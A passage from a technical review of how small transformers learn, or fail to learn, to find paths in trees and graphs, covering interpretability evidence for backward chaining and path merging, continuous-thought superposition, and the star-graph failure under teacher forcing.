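They report one causal test that includes the fallback. They repeated the scrubbing experiment but left intact the information that the last two heads received from the ends of edges and from the register tokens. The network kept most of its performance on paths of every length, which confirms that the important information on long paths comes from those positions. The test can't show how much of the performance is due to the fallback, because it also preserved the partial paths stored at the register tokens. Deduction heads read from the ends of edges too, so any further climbing by the last two heads would also have survived. A more specific test would change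 only whether a child appears to be a leaf and check whether the network then avoids it.

### Limits of the tree experiment

This detailed account concerns one trained network, and another with the same design could learn something else from the same data. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research in which small changes to the training settings and initial weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, by Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, describes a circuit in toy transformers that appears to trace back from a goal to the current state. This supports the Brinkmann result, but it isn't an independent replication because two researchers worked on both projects.

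The input format also made the task easier. Each node has two tokens, one for when it begins an edge and one for when it ends one. In the example tree, node 15 begins the edge 15→9 and ends the edge 1→15. To find the parent of 15, a head needs only the edge 1→15, which the separate tokens distinguish from 15→9 immediately. With a single token for node 15, the network would first have to compute the node's role from its position. Ordinary text rarely marks such roles so clearly, and Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large language models use similar mechanisms.

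They trained the network on shuffled edge lists but, according to their statement of limitations, analysed it only on lists in backward order, which run from the edges at the leaves to the edges at the root. They report, as a preliminary observation, that other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms with small variations. The published version of the paper does illustrate the climb on shuffled lists. The order should matter little for the climb at the last position, which can attend to the whole list, but it could matter more for work done inside the list, where each position can attend only to the edges before it.

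The network uses later steps to choose the present one, but it doesn't compare routes. In a tree, only one edge leads into each node, so the network can work up from the goal through a chain of lookups, without meeting a fork or abandoning a branch. Its success therefore doesn't show that a transformer could plan on a graph in which several edges lead into the same node.

### Learning to climb a tree by gradient descent

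Finding a mechanism in one network does not explain why training produced it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed a simpler version of this question mathematically in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*. They proved that training can teach a single-layer transformer to find paths in trees if it writes out the intermediate steps.

In the backward task, the network writes the path from the goal up to the root. In the forward task, it writes that path and then writes it again in reverse. For the example tree, the forward task takes eight steps of one edge each: 9–15, 15–1, 1–3 and 3–10 on the way up, then 10–3, 3–1, 1–15 and 15–9 on the way down.

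The network for the backward task has one attention head. Each edge enters as a single vector with the parent in the upper half and the child in the lower half. If X contains all the parents and Y all the children, the network's next output is

o = [X; Y] · softmax(Yᵀ B x)

where x is the current node and B is the matrix that training adjusts. The expression Yᵀ B x gives every edge a score by comparing its child with the current node. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the edges.

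The ideal B scores an edge α if its child is the current node and 0 otherwise. In a tree with 15 edges, the input has 17 columns, including one for the root and one for the goal. With α = 10, the correct edge would receive e^10 / (e^10 + 16), or about 99.9% of the weight, so the output is almost exactly that edge. Its parent then becomes the current node, and the process repeats. A deduction head performs the same operation, but the six-layer network applies it in successive layers of one forward pass, while here a single layer repeats it at every written step.

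The forward task requires two heads. One finds the next edge, and the other tracks the stage with a marker, which it switches when the network reaches the root. On the way back down, the first head can retrieve the edges the network wrote on the way up, so it doesn't have to select among children.

Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches these solutions. Training starts with all the trainable weights at zero, so every edge receives the same attention. In the backward task, the scores for matching nodes then grow while the others stay small. Reducing the training error to ε takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε for the backward task and 1/ε^(3/2) for the forward task. With enough training, the network's error also becomes small on trees of other shapes and sizes, as long as their nodes come from the same set of labels. In experiments, they trained on perfectly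 balanced binary trees and tested on 1,024 random trees with up to three children per node. The test error approached zero on both tasks.

The proof does not explain how the six-layer network learned its circuit. That network had to choose the first move down from the root before writing anything else. In the forward task of Yang and colleagues, the network writes out the whole route from goal to root before its first move down, so each prediction takes only one lookup and needs no hidden look-ahead. Its training examples include this upward path, so it learns backward chaining from demonstrations. The six-layer network learned backward chaining even though it was trained only on paths from root to goal.

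Their setup also removes some of the work that the six-layer network had to learn. The input already joins the two ends of each edge, the network has no MLPs, and several of its matrices stay fixed at convenient values. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) instead gave the ends of each edge as separate tokens. They proved that a single layer then needs a capacity (the number of heads times the vector size times the numerical precision) that grows at least in proportion to the number of edges, even to find the one edge that leaves a given node. With two layers, a much smaller network is enough. Its first layer copies information from the preceding token, much like the first layer that Brinkmann and colleagues found.

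Ma and Sojoudi also object that proofs about trees largely avoid the problem of search, since a tree has at most one path between any two nodes. They therefore studied directed graphs with loops and dead ends. They proved that a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search under idealised training on carefully chosen examples. The transformer follows one branch and, if it hits a dead end, goes back and tries another until it reaches the goal. It writes out every move, including failed ones, so this result too concerns search in the written output.

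*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the assumption that the prompt describes the tree, so the network has to discover the tree by moving through it. It learns from the outcomes of its attempts, without examples of when to turn back. The network can't chain backward at the start, because it can't look up the goal's parent until it has found the edge between them.

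## Tracking many partial paths at once

A six-layer network that climbs one edge per layer can trace back at most five edges from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their network gets further by also climbing from several other nodes in parallel, at other positions in the prompt, and joining these partial paths at the last position. Saparov and colleagues report a more thorough version, in which the network stores partial results for every node in the graph and can combine them at every layer.

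### Register tokens in the tree model

The extra climbs take place at register tokens, positions whose own content the network doesn't need. Some of these are commas and the vertical bar, which contain no information about the tree. Others hold the first node of an edge. The first layer copies that node to the second node's position, so later layers can use the original position for other work.

At each register token, the head in layer 1 copies a node from earlier in the edge list. The deduction heads then climb from that node, as they do from the goal at the last position. A head applies the same weights at every position, so the extra chains need no extra layers.

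One of the displayed prompts has a nine-edge path:

```
10→11, 12→10, 6→12, 3→2, 0→6, 4→3, 15→0, 14→4, 13→15, 8→14, 5→13, 7→8, 1→5, 9→7, 9→1 | 11 : 9
```

The correct path is 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11, and the network must first choose between 1 and 7. Suppose, for illustration, that one register token starts from node 6 and another from node 13, and that both come late enough in the list to see the edges they need. After layer 4, the network holds three chains:

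| Position | Starting node | Chain after layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last position | 11 (the goal) | 11, 10, 12, 6 |
| First register token | 6 | 6, 0, 15, 13 |
| Second register token | 13 | 13, 5, 1, 9 |

The chain at the last position ends at 6, where the first register token's chain begins. Copying that chain extends the last position's chain up to 13, and the second register token's chain continues from there to the root. These two joins, one in layer 5 and one in layer 6, complete the path and show that the move from 9 is to 1. Without them, the last position would reach only 15 by layer 6, three edges below node 1. The fallback rule that favours children with children of their own couldn't decide between 1 and 7, because both have them.

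To check whether the register tokens hold such chains, Brinkmann and colleagues first examined the attention patterns. Each head puts nearly all its attention on one position at a time, so they could tell which node it retrieves. From this they worked out the chain each register token should hold, then trained a linear probe to predict the chain's edges from the activations after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 92.82% on 8,000 test examples. Since the expected chains come from the network's own attention, this result mainly confirms that the activations retain what the heads retrieved. It doesn't show that the last position reads the chains.

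In a patching experiment on trees with long paths, the researchers replaced the activations at the register tokens after layer 4 with activations from another such tree. They measured the effect only where the current node had several children, so that more than one next step was possible. Over 10 runs of 1,000 samples each, the replacement had no effect on the logit difference when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a marked effect beyond that.

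The effect therefore appears at almost exactly the distance where the climb from the goal ends. Most of the climbing at the register tokens is complete by layer 4, and the replaced activations can reach the last position only through the heads in layers 5 and 6, the two that failed the causal scrubbing test on long paths. Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses information from the register tokens to choose moves at distant forks.

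These results are weaker evidence that the chains are the information that matters, because the patch replaced everything at those positions. The replacement also came from a real tree, so some of the damage may come from adding wrong chains rather than removing the right ones. A more specific test would change a single link. If the second register token held 13, 5, 7, 9 instead of 13, 5, 1, 9, a network that joins chains should choose 7. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that both the chains and the fallback rule influence long paths.

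### Starting nodes chosen before the goal appears

Because of causal masking, a register token inside the edge list must hold the same chain whatever the goal is. All but one of the register tokens in the displayed examples lie among the last three edges or on the vertical bar. The exception, by the paper's numbering, is at the goal's position.

The tree has little influence on the starting nodes either. Brinkmann and colleagues examined 1,000 trees and found that each register token usually starts from the same node label. Labels are random, so the node with that label may be anywhere in the tree. Position 36, for example, starts from node 6 most of the time. It starts from another node if 6 has not yet appeared in the list or if 6 is a leaf, since a leaf is never the first node of an edge. The weights of the first head partly explain this pattern, because they match particular positions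 with particular labels.

The paper calls these nodes "subgoals", but "starting nodes" would be more accurate. In planning, a subgoal usually means a state that the planner tries to reach because it lies on the way to the goal. Here the network selects the node before it has any information about the goal, then works upwards from the node, not towards it. If the last position later joins two chains at node 6, that node does become an intermediate point on the route, but only because the goal has made that chain relevant.

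Arbitrary starting nodes can still be useful in these trees. A nine-edge path passes through 10 of the 16 nodes, so a node picked at random is more likely than not to be on it. A chain that starts outside the path may also help, because it climbs towards the root and joins the path where its branch splits off. A few fixed starting nodes would probably be far less useful in a much larger tree, where a path covers only a small share of the nodes.

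The order of the edges also matters. In the backward order that the researchers analysed, edges near the root come last, so positions near the end of the list can attend to almost the whole tree. In a shuffled list, a chain at a register token must stop when its next edge comes after that token in the prompt. This is consistent with the preliminary observation that the network uses different register tokens for other edge orders.

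### Path merging with reachable sets

In the tree network, the chains meet at one position near the end of the computation. Saparov and colleagues propose that their network, trained on directed acyclic graphs, merges paths throughout the computation. Each node's position holds a reachable set, which contains the nodes reachable from that node within some number of steps. In each layer, the attention head finds a node at the edge of this set, copies the set held there, and stores the union of the two.

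If the graph contains the chain 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9, merging can proceed as follows:

| After layer | Set at vertex 1 | Set at vertex 3 | Set at vertex 5 | One-edge-per-layer climb from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | at 9 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 | at 8 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 | at 7 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 | at 6 |

In layer 3, the set at vertex 1 already includes vertex 3, so vertex 1 copies the set at vertex 3 and extends its own to vertex 5. In layer 4, it copies the set at vertex 5, which by then extends to vertex 9, so its own set now spans all eight edges. The climb would need nine layers to cover the same distance. In the best case, ℓ layers of merging cover 2^(ℓ−1) edges, while ℓ layers of the climb cover ℓ − 1. With six layers, merging can therefore cover 32 edges and the climb five.

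This speed depends on computing sets for vertices that may turn out to be irrelevant. Vertex 1 can jump from 5 to 9 in one layer only because the network has already been building a set for vertex 5. The network also builds sets for vertices unrelated to the start or the goal.

A large reachable set isn't enough to choose the next move. If vertex 1 has a second child, 10, then finding 9 in the set at vertex 1 shows only that the goal is reachable. To choose between 2 and 10, the network must determine which child's set contains 9. It could also store at each vertex the set of vertices that can reach it. The set at 9 would then contain 2 but not 10. Saparov and colleagues allow for both directions.

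### Reconstructing the merges from attention weights

The evidence for path merging comes from a method that reconstructs the computation separately for each input. It has four stages:

1. Change individual attention weights, as described earlier, and mark a weight in the last layer as important if the change lowers the score of the network's original answer by more than 0.4. In earlier layers, also mark weights that noticeably affect the important weights in the last layer.
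2. Find out why the two positions joined by each important weight match. Replace one vertex's label with an unused label, or blank out the code for one token's position, while holding the earlier attention patterns fixed. If the match between the two positions changes by more than a threshold, it depends on that label or position.
3. Work upwards from the first layer, where each position contains only its own label and place in the prompt. Accept an attention operation only if both positions already contain the features on which their match depends. Then add those features to the record for the receiving position.
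4. Discard every operation that has no accepted route to the output. Of the remaining operations, keep only merges and copies from vertices that are reachable from the start or the goal.

An input counts as explained only if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, the reconstruction contains an unbroken sequence of merges from that vertex's token in the first layer to the last position in the last layer.

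Saparov and colleagues applied this method to 2,000 held-out inputs, 100 for each look-ahead depth. They report that path merging explains almost all examples in the trained networks, but acknowledge that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some of them. The method did not find path merging in a network with random weights. This control matters because a network with six layers and 128 tokens has about 98,000 attention weights per input, and connected sequences among them might meet a loose criterion by chance.

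The trained networks do not double their reach at every layer, however. The researchers call a merge maximal if it combines the largest sets available at that layer. If vertex 1 holds {1, 2}, copying {2, 3} from vertex 2 is a maximal merge, but copying from vertex 2 when it holds only {2} is not. The share of maximal merges was notably below 1. The task did not require perfect doubling, which would cover 32 edges in six layers, because the greatest look-ahead depth that fitted in the input was 20. The results therefore support parallel merging, but exponential growth is an upper limit that these networks did not reach. The researchers suggest that this shortfall is why a network trained on depths up to 12 could manage 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

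The reconstruction's rules also limit what it can show. Stage 4 discards every operation that is neither a merge nor a copy from a reachable vertex, so a shortcut could contribute to the answer without lowering the share of inputs explained. The criterion doesn't require the accepted operations to reproduce the answer alone, as a causal scrubbing test would. It also applies only to vertices on the correct path. It can show that information about those vertices reaches the last position, but not how the network then selects the next vertex or whether it has also collected the sets for the wrong branches.

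In this method, too, a position "contains" vertex 9 only in the sense that a traceable series of attention operations depended on 9 and passed it along. This doesn't show that the position represents 9 as *reachable from* 1. Researchers could test whether it does by replacing the set at one vertex with a set from another graph and checking whether the network's choice changes accordingly.

The method could also miss real merges. It changes one weight at a time, so it may miss two operations that can each compensate for the loss of the other, and it ignores effects below its thresholds. The share explained could therefore be too low as well as too high. The untrained network rules out coincidence, but a trained network known to use a different algorithm would be a harder test of whether the method finds path merging where there is none.

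### How the two networks differ

| | Tree network (Brinkmann and colleagues) | Graph network (Saparov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | Yes | No |
| Can positions in the edge list use the goal? | No | Yes |
| Where partial results are | The last position and some register tokens | The position of every vertex |
| What each position holds | One chain | A set of vertices |
| Direction of search | From child to parent | Either direction |
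| Where the joins happen | At the last position, in the final layers | At every vertex, in successive layers |
| Ideal reach with six layers | About nine edges, with two joins as above | 32 edges |

The missing causal mask explains several of these differences, because without it the order of the edges doesn't limit which sets a vertex can merge. In a model with a causal mask, a vertex can merge only sets from earlier positions. Doubling at every layer would then depend on a favourable edge order, unless the network did the merging at positions after the edge list.

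The mask also affects what we can infer about planning from a partial path, because it limits when the network can use the goal. The tree network does most of its parallel work without the goal and uses it only at the end, when the last position selects the chains it needs. In the graph network, each vertex could in principle use the goal from the first layer onward and expand only the sets that seem relevant. The proposed algorithm builds a set for every vertex, so it doesn't require this, but the reconstruction doesn't rule it out. Even a masked network could use the goal while processing the edge list if the goal came first in the prompt.

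If these accounts are right, both networks look ahead, but the type of evidence differs. In the tree network, the researchers disrupted the stored results and observed the effect at forks of known depth. In the graph network, they traced the computation in much more detail but did not replace one partial result with another.

### Several branches in one vector

Register tokens and reachable sets let a model do more within a single forward pass. Related research studies search across several passes. Ordinarily, each pass adds only its predicted token to the input of the next. In Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), a training method from 2024, the model skips the token and feeds the last layer's vector, called a continuous thought, back as the next input. A written step commits the model to one continuation, but *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning in chess, explains that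 a continuous thought could in principle represent several at once. Researchers call this superposition.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with two layers can search a graph this way. Its task is to decide which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a root. If V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, and u_v is the vector for node v, then thought number c is

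t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c

In the eight-node tree from earlier, with 5 as the root, the first thought combines the vectors for 5, 3 and 2 in equal parts. The second adds 8, 7 and 4, the third adds 1, and the fourth adds 6. If the candidates are 6 and an unconnected node, 9, the fourth thought gives 6 a weight of 1/√8, or about 0.35, and 9 a weight of zero.

In the construction, the first layer copies the two nodes of each edge to a marker token after the edge. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose first node it contains and adds the second node. An MLP then removes small stray weights and makes the remaining weights equal. Repeating this D times is enough for any graph with diameter D, the greatest distance between two connected nodes.

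Each thought extends the search by one edge, so superposition doesn't cover distance any faster than a deduction head does. It avoids having to try branches one after another, but the construction needs vectors whose size grows with the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a graph with n nodes, the best known method with written steps takes on the order of n² steps, but Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a shorter method exists, so the theorem doesn't prove that written steps are worse.

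Suitable parameters exist, but that doesn't mean training will find them, especially since the training examples show only one correct path. A follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), analyses a single number, μ, that controls how strongly a thought attends to the edges leaving the nodes it contains. A node's weight in the next thought is its current weight plus μ times the combined weight of the nodes with edges into it. If μ is 0, the search doesn't expand. If μ is very large, the node with the most incoming edges dominates and the other branches get almost no weight.

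They proved that training pushes μ to a finite value whenever the next node on the demonstrated path has fewer incoming edges from explored nodes than some other node does. In that case, the network keeps several branches because local information doesn't determine which is correct. If the demonstrated node has the most such edges, μ grows without limit. The proof assumes that the first layer already gathers the edges and that earlier thoughts are already even mixtures, and it replaces the usual attention with a simpler linear form. In a trained two-layer network with 96.2% accuracy, the closest measurable counterpart of μ rose and then levelled off after about 125 epochs (passes through the training data), as the theory predicts.

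Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on three- or four-step questions from ProsQA, a collection of artificial graph problems. It was almost always right. Networks that wrote out their steps solved about 75% of the questions with two layers and 83% with 12, where guessing would give 50%. The first network's continuous thoughts resembled the vectors of reachable nodes more than those of unreachable ones. This also held when the researchers trained the network to predict randomly chosen nodes at the right distance instead of the nodes on the correct path.

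The mixtures were far from even. While producing the first thought, the network gave edges from reachable nodes an average attention score of 2.12, against 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth thought, those averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path scored 2.23, so the network was mostly following the correct path. These measurements are also observational, so they don't show that the network uses the information about several branches.

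Later experiments removed the thoughts altogether. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared networks trained from scratch with pretrained models that they fine-tuned to use continuous thoughts. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model from 2019, and added a control that went through the same training stages but used fixed learned tokens in place of the vectors fed back by Coconut. All these networks answered ProsQA questions, in a simplified version for those trained from scratch:

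| Network | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 2 layers (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 12 layers (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | 91.2% | 34.1% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 (Aswal and colleagues) | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Control without feedback (Aswal and colleagues) | 95.4% | 95.6% |

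The networks trained from scratch clearly depend on their thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that these thoughts encode both the correct next node and its competitors. Widening the vectors improved accuracy much more than adding layers did, which fits a method that needs room for many nodes. However, the drop to 13.8% probably reflects more than the loss of the search results. Guessing between two candidates would be far more accurate, so removing the thoughts probably also disrupts how the network produces an answer.

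In the fine-tuned models, the thoughts contribute almost nothing on this task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the final answer dominated the readout before the first thought and stayed dominant throughout. They saw no sign of a search advancing step by step. Three larger fine-tuned models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, lost at most one percentage point without their thoughts.

Aswal and colleagues found that probability spreads over candidate nodes and then concentrates on those that lead to the target, a pattern that earlier work had interpreted as a parallel search. But the control without feedback showed it too, so the pattern can't be evidence that feeding vectors back produces a search. The control also scored far higher than the 79.0% reached by a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its steps. Much of Coconut's advantage on this task may therefore come from its training schedule,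 which forces the model to manage without written steps by removing them one stage at a time.

A network might use its thoughts when they are present but still be able to answer without them. To check, Aswal and colleagues ran the models on a question with a different answer and patched in thoughts from the original question. On the graph task, this recovered none of the original behaviour, whereas patching the prompt positions recovered most of it. On arithmetic problems, however, removing the thoughts cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the method can produce thoughts that the model's answers depend on.

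On the graph task, then, the fine-tuned GPT-2 must distinguish the two candidates in the forward pass that produces the answer, without using its thoughts. These experiments don't show whether it searches the graph in that pass or relies on a shortcut.

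## When training produces search and when it produces a shortcut

The tree and acyclic-graph networks learned to search, but other networks trained on very similar problems did not. A network may fail because it has too few layers, or vectors that are too small, to carry out the algorithm, so no setting of its weights would work. It may also fail because suitable weights exist but training doesn't find them. A larger network can fix the first problem, while the second usually requires different training data or a different objective.

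### The star-graph failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that networks did no better than guessing when asked for the path to a goal on a star graph, even though working backwards from the goal involves no choices. They trained a small transformer from scratch, fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and also tried Mamba, a network with a different design. In each experiment, the network trained on 200,000 stars of one shape and learned to fit them perfectly. On new stars of the same shape, it wrote the correct path about 1/k of the time, where k is the number of chains in the star.

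They attribute this to teacher forcing, the standard way of training language models, in which the network predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens as input. Suppose a star has five chains, and the path from the centre, 20, to the goal, 9, is 20, 7, 12, 3, 9. Only 7 requires look-ahead, because once the input contains 7, the network can copy 12, 3 and 9 from the edge list one at a time without using the goal, as in the eight-node tree.

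A network that has learned to copy but not to choose guesses the first node and then follows that chain to its end. Its chance of writing the whole path is

1/5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 20%

or 1/k in general, however long the chains are. During training the same network predicts (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 80% of the nodes correctly, because teacher forcing puts it back on the right chain after a wrong first guess.

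Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. To test for it, they gave trained networks a randomly chosen first node. That node's chain usually led away from the goal, but the networks followed it almost 100% of the time, except on stars with many chains.

The first node still provides a training signal, but a poor one. To predict 7, the network must look up 3 from 9, then 12 from 3, then 7 from 12. If any lookup is wrong, the prediction is no better than a guess, so learning only some of the lookups does not improve it. If there were 10 candidate operations for each lookup, only one of the 1,000 combinations would work. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to learn the first node grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

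In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) separated the effect of the shortcut from that of the missing training signal by training networks to predict only the first node, which leaves nothing to copy. All 11 training runs still failed at every size from two to five chains. The shortcut therefore harms learning indirectly, because the network learns to copy the later nodes when it could have learned from them how to trace a chain.

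Frydenlund also proved that a transformer with a causal mask can solve the task. He wrote the solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. The program needs separate rules for edges that come before and after the current edge in the prompt, which may make it hard to learn. But suitable weights exist, at least for a large enough transformer, so the failure doesn't show a general limit on what transformers can represent.

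### Repairs to the objective and the examples

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two repairs. One was "teacherless" training, which replaced the correct path in the input with copies of an uninformative token, so the network had to predict every node from the graph and the goal alone. Most networks could not fit the training data this way, but on some of the easier star graphs, networks learned the task and solved new examples. On a star with five chains, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal. This suggests the network learned the route backwards, starting with the node next to the goal, which takes only one lookup to find.

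The other fix was to train the network to write the path from the goal to the centre. Even small networks trained from scratch then succeeded, because finding each node takes only one lookup. But reversing the path removes the need for look-ahead, so this success doesn't show that a network can learn to choose the first node of a forward path.

Later work kept the forward path and added predictions about more distant tokens. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared several objectives on eight-layer transformers. On a star with five chains of length five, only the networks trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. Those with extra output heads for several future tokens failed. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) instead used register tokens to predict further ahead, and a GPT-2 Large fine-tuned this way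 solved stars of several sizes.

The scores in these papers are not always comparable. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the original fixed set of 200,000 examples, while the papers that introduced two competing methods generated new graphs for every batch. The 2025 paper attributes those methods' lower scores in its own tests to this difference.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that a new objective isn't necessary. He trained eight-layer transformers with a causal mask on a continuous supply of new stars. Ordinary training still failed, even on stars with only nine nodes, but each of these changes made small stars learnable:

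- hiding some of the correct earlier nodes during training, or replacing them with random ones
- naming a node partway along the chain as the goal
- mixing chains of different lengths
- training on trees with side branches, then testing on stars

Frydenlund's explanation is that they all give the network easier versions of the same problem. In the example above, the network can find 7 with one lookup if the named node is 12, and with two if it is 3. The network can therefore learn one lookup at a time. Training can succeed without blocking the copying shortcut, since naming a nearer node or varying the chain length leaves it available.

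This would also explain why Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned backward chaining under ordinary teacher forcing. The training trees had goals at many depths and several forks along a path, so many forks were only one or two edges from the goal.

None of these repairs kept working reliably as the chains became longer or more numerous. Earlier researchers had also tried naming a node partway along the chain, but it had not worked. When Frydenlund repeated that experiment under conditions closer to the original ones, the model learned the task in only three of 20 runs.

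In another experiment, Frydenlund had the network write out the first and last node of every chain before giving its answer. Only four of 80 runs learned to solve the star. The networks identified the first and last nodes but could not pair them up. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in tracing a chain, not in planning. Tracing and planning are hard to separate here, because a network has to trace a chain before it can make the right choice at the centre.

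Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing also harms tasks such as story-writing, where an author may need to settle the backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first in the text. Frydenlund considers this conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because such small changes make the star task learnable. His results refute the claim that next-token training can't teach this kind of look-ahead, but they don't show how often real text contains the easier versions of a problem that his changes depend on.

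### Training on greater look-ahead depths

Saparov and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly. They trained the same six-layer network on three kinds of graph with up to 41 vertices, using 883 million examples of each:

| Training graphs | How the researchers built them | Result on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Random edges, with at most four parents per vertex | Low accuracy at greater depths, including some that occurred in training |
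| Star | Varying numbers and lengths of chains | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naive ones |
| Balanced | Every look-ahead depth up to 20 equally often | Near perfect on all three kinds |

The naive graphs rarely require much search, because their look-ahead depth is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. At depth 1, a rule that avoids dead ends, like the fallback in the tree network, is enough. The network trained on the naive graphs already had low accuracy at depth 5, which occurred in training but very rarely.

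To make a balanced graph of depth L, the researchers started with a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and added wrong branches of L or L + 1 edges, so that no wrong branch ended early. This still left clues, because the start was the only vertex without a parent and every other vertex had exactly one. So they added a chain leading into the start and extra vertices with several parents and children.

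The network trained only on depths up to 12 solved depths 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. Its size did not cause this limit, because the same design solved depths up to 20 when its training included them.

The network that Saparov and colleagues trained on stars learned to search, unlike those of Bachmann and Nagarajan. It had no causal mask, was trained on a continuous supply of new stars of varying size, and had to predict only the next vertex. Frydenlund considers the variation in size decisive, and his finding that a network trained to predict only the first node of a fixed-size star still fails supports him. But Saparov and colleagues' experiment differed from the original in several ways at once, so its result alone can't show which difference mattered.

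### Problems beyond a network's capacity

Deeper training examples can also do harm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to decide, for every pair of nodes in an undirected graph, whether a path connects them. Each answer is yes or no, so the network doesn't have to choose a next step.

A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs classified every pair of nodes correctly in almost all new graphs of the same kind. But it did so in almost none of the graphs made of two separate 10-node chains or two separate 10-node cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other).

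To find out whether the network was too small, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that appends each layer's output to the vector instead of adding it. At the start, each node's vector lists the node and its neighbours, so it covers a distance of one edge. If the vectors cover r edges after some layer, then in the next layer a node can attend to any node whose list overlaps with its own, which may be up to 2r edges away. Copying that node's list adds another r edges, so the range grows to 3r. The range is therefore 3 edges after one layer, 9 after two, and 3^L after L.

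The same result follows from multiplying matrices. Let A be the adjacency matrix with 1s added on the diagonal, so an entry of A^n is positive exactly when two nodes are at most n edges apart. With the simplest choice of weights, and leaving out a scaling factor, the first layer turns the input [I, A] into

(I + A²) [I, A] = [I + A², A + A³]

The highest power is now 3, and each further layer triples it.

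Ye and colleagues prove that an L-layer network of this type can be correct on every graph of diameter up to 3^L. They also prove that if all the weights are nonnegative, any such network fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1 once the graphs are large enough. They did not restrict the weights in their experiments, but networks with two and three layers still answered reliably only up to 9 and 27 edges, respectively. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

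The chains in the failed test were exactly nine edges long, so two layers should have been enough. The network had instead learned a rule based on degree, the number of edges at a node. The rule is that two nodes are probably connected if both have many edges. This works well on random graphs, but in the pair of cliques every node has nine edges, so the rule wrongly predicts paths between the two cliques.

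Suppose two connected nodes in a training graph are 12 edges apart. A two-layer network can't detect the path, but the pair is labeled as connected, so strengthening the degree rule reduces the error on it. If all connected pairs are at most nine edges apart, the algorithm can classify all of them correctly, and the degree rule mainly causes errors on disconnected graphs, so training weakens the rule. Ye and colleagues prove versions of both claims under assumptions that include nonnegative weights and a simplified loss.

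The researchers then removed graphs whose diameter exceeded the network's capacity from the training data. In a one-layer network, the part that implements the algorithm then accounted for nearly all of the squared norm of the weights. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs of diameter nine or less learned to solve the two chains and improved on the cliques. Leaving a small share of graphs beyond capacity in the training data did little harm. Removing too many graphs was harmful, as a network with a capacity of three failed on longer paths when trained only on diameters up to two.

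These experiments are good evidence that the training data determine which solution a network learns, although measuring the weights doesn't test how the network computes an individual answer. They are also compatible with Saparov and colleagues' finding that deep training examples help. With path merging, six layers can in theory cover 32 edges, so depths of up to 20 were within that network's capacity.

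### Choosing edges by distance

Some networks may solve path-finding problems without tracing paths or relying on a crude shortcut. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs that had up to 10 nodes and could contain loops. On test graphs that did not appear in training, the network wrote a correct shortest path 99.42% of the time. They found no sign of a step-by-step search and propose that the network compares distances between edges.

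Their method, called Spectral Line Navigation, begins with the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node. Two of these nodes are neighbours if the original edges share an endpoint. The normalised Laplacian of the line graph is

L̄ = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A is now the line graph's adjacency matrix, without added 1s, and D is a diagonal matrix of its nodes' degrees. The eigenvectors of L̄ with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues provide coordinates for the edges, and edges that are close in the graph tend to get similar coordinates.

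Take a graph with the edges 5–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Its line graph is a chain of four nodes, and the first useful eigenvector gives the edges the coordinates 1.00, 0.71, −0.71 and −1.00. To travel from 1 to 4, the method repeatedly picks the edge at the current node that is closest to an edge at the target:

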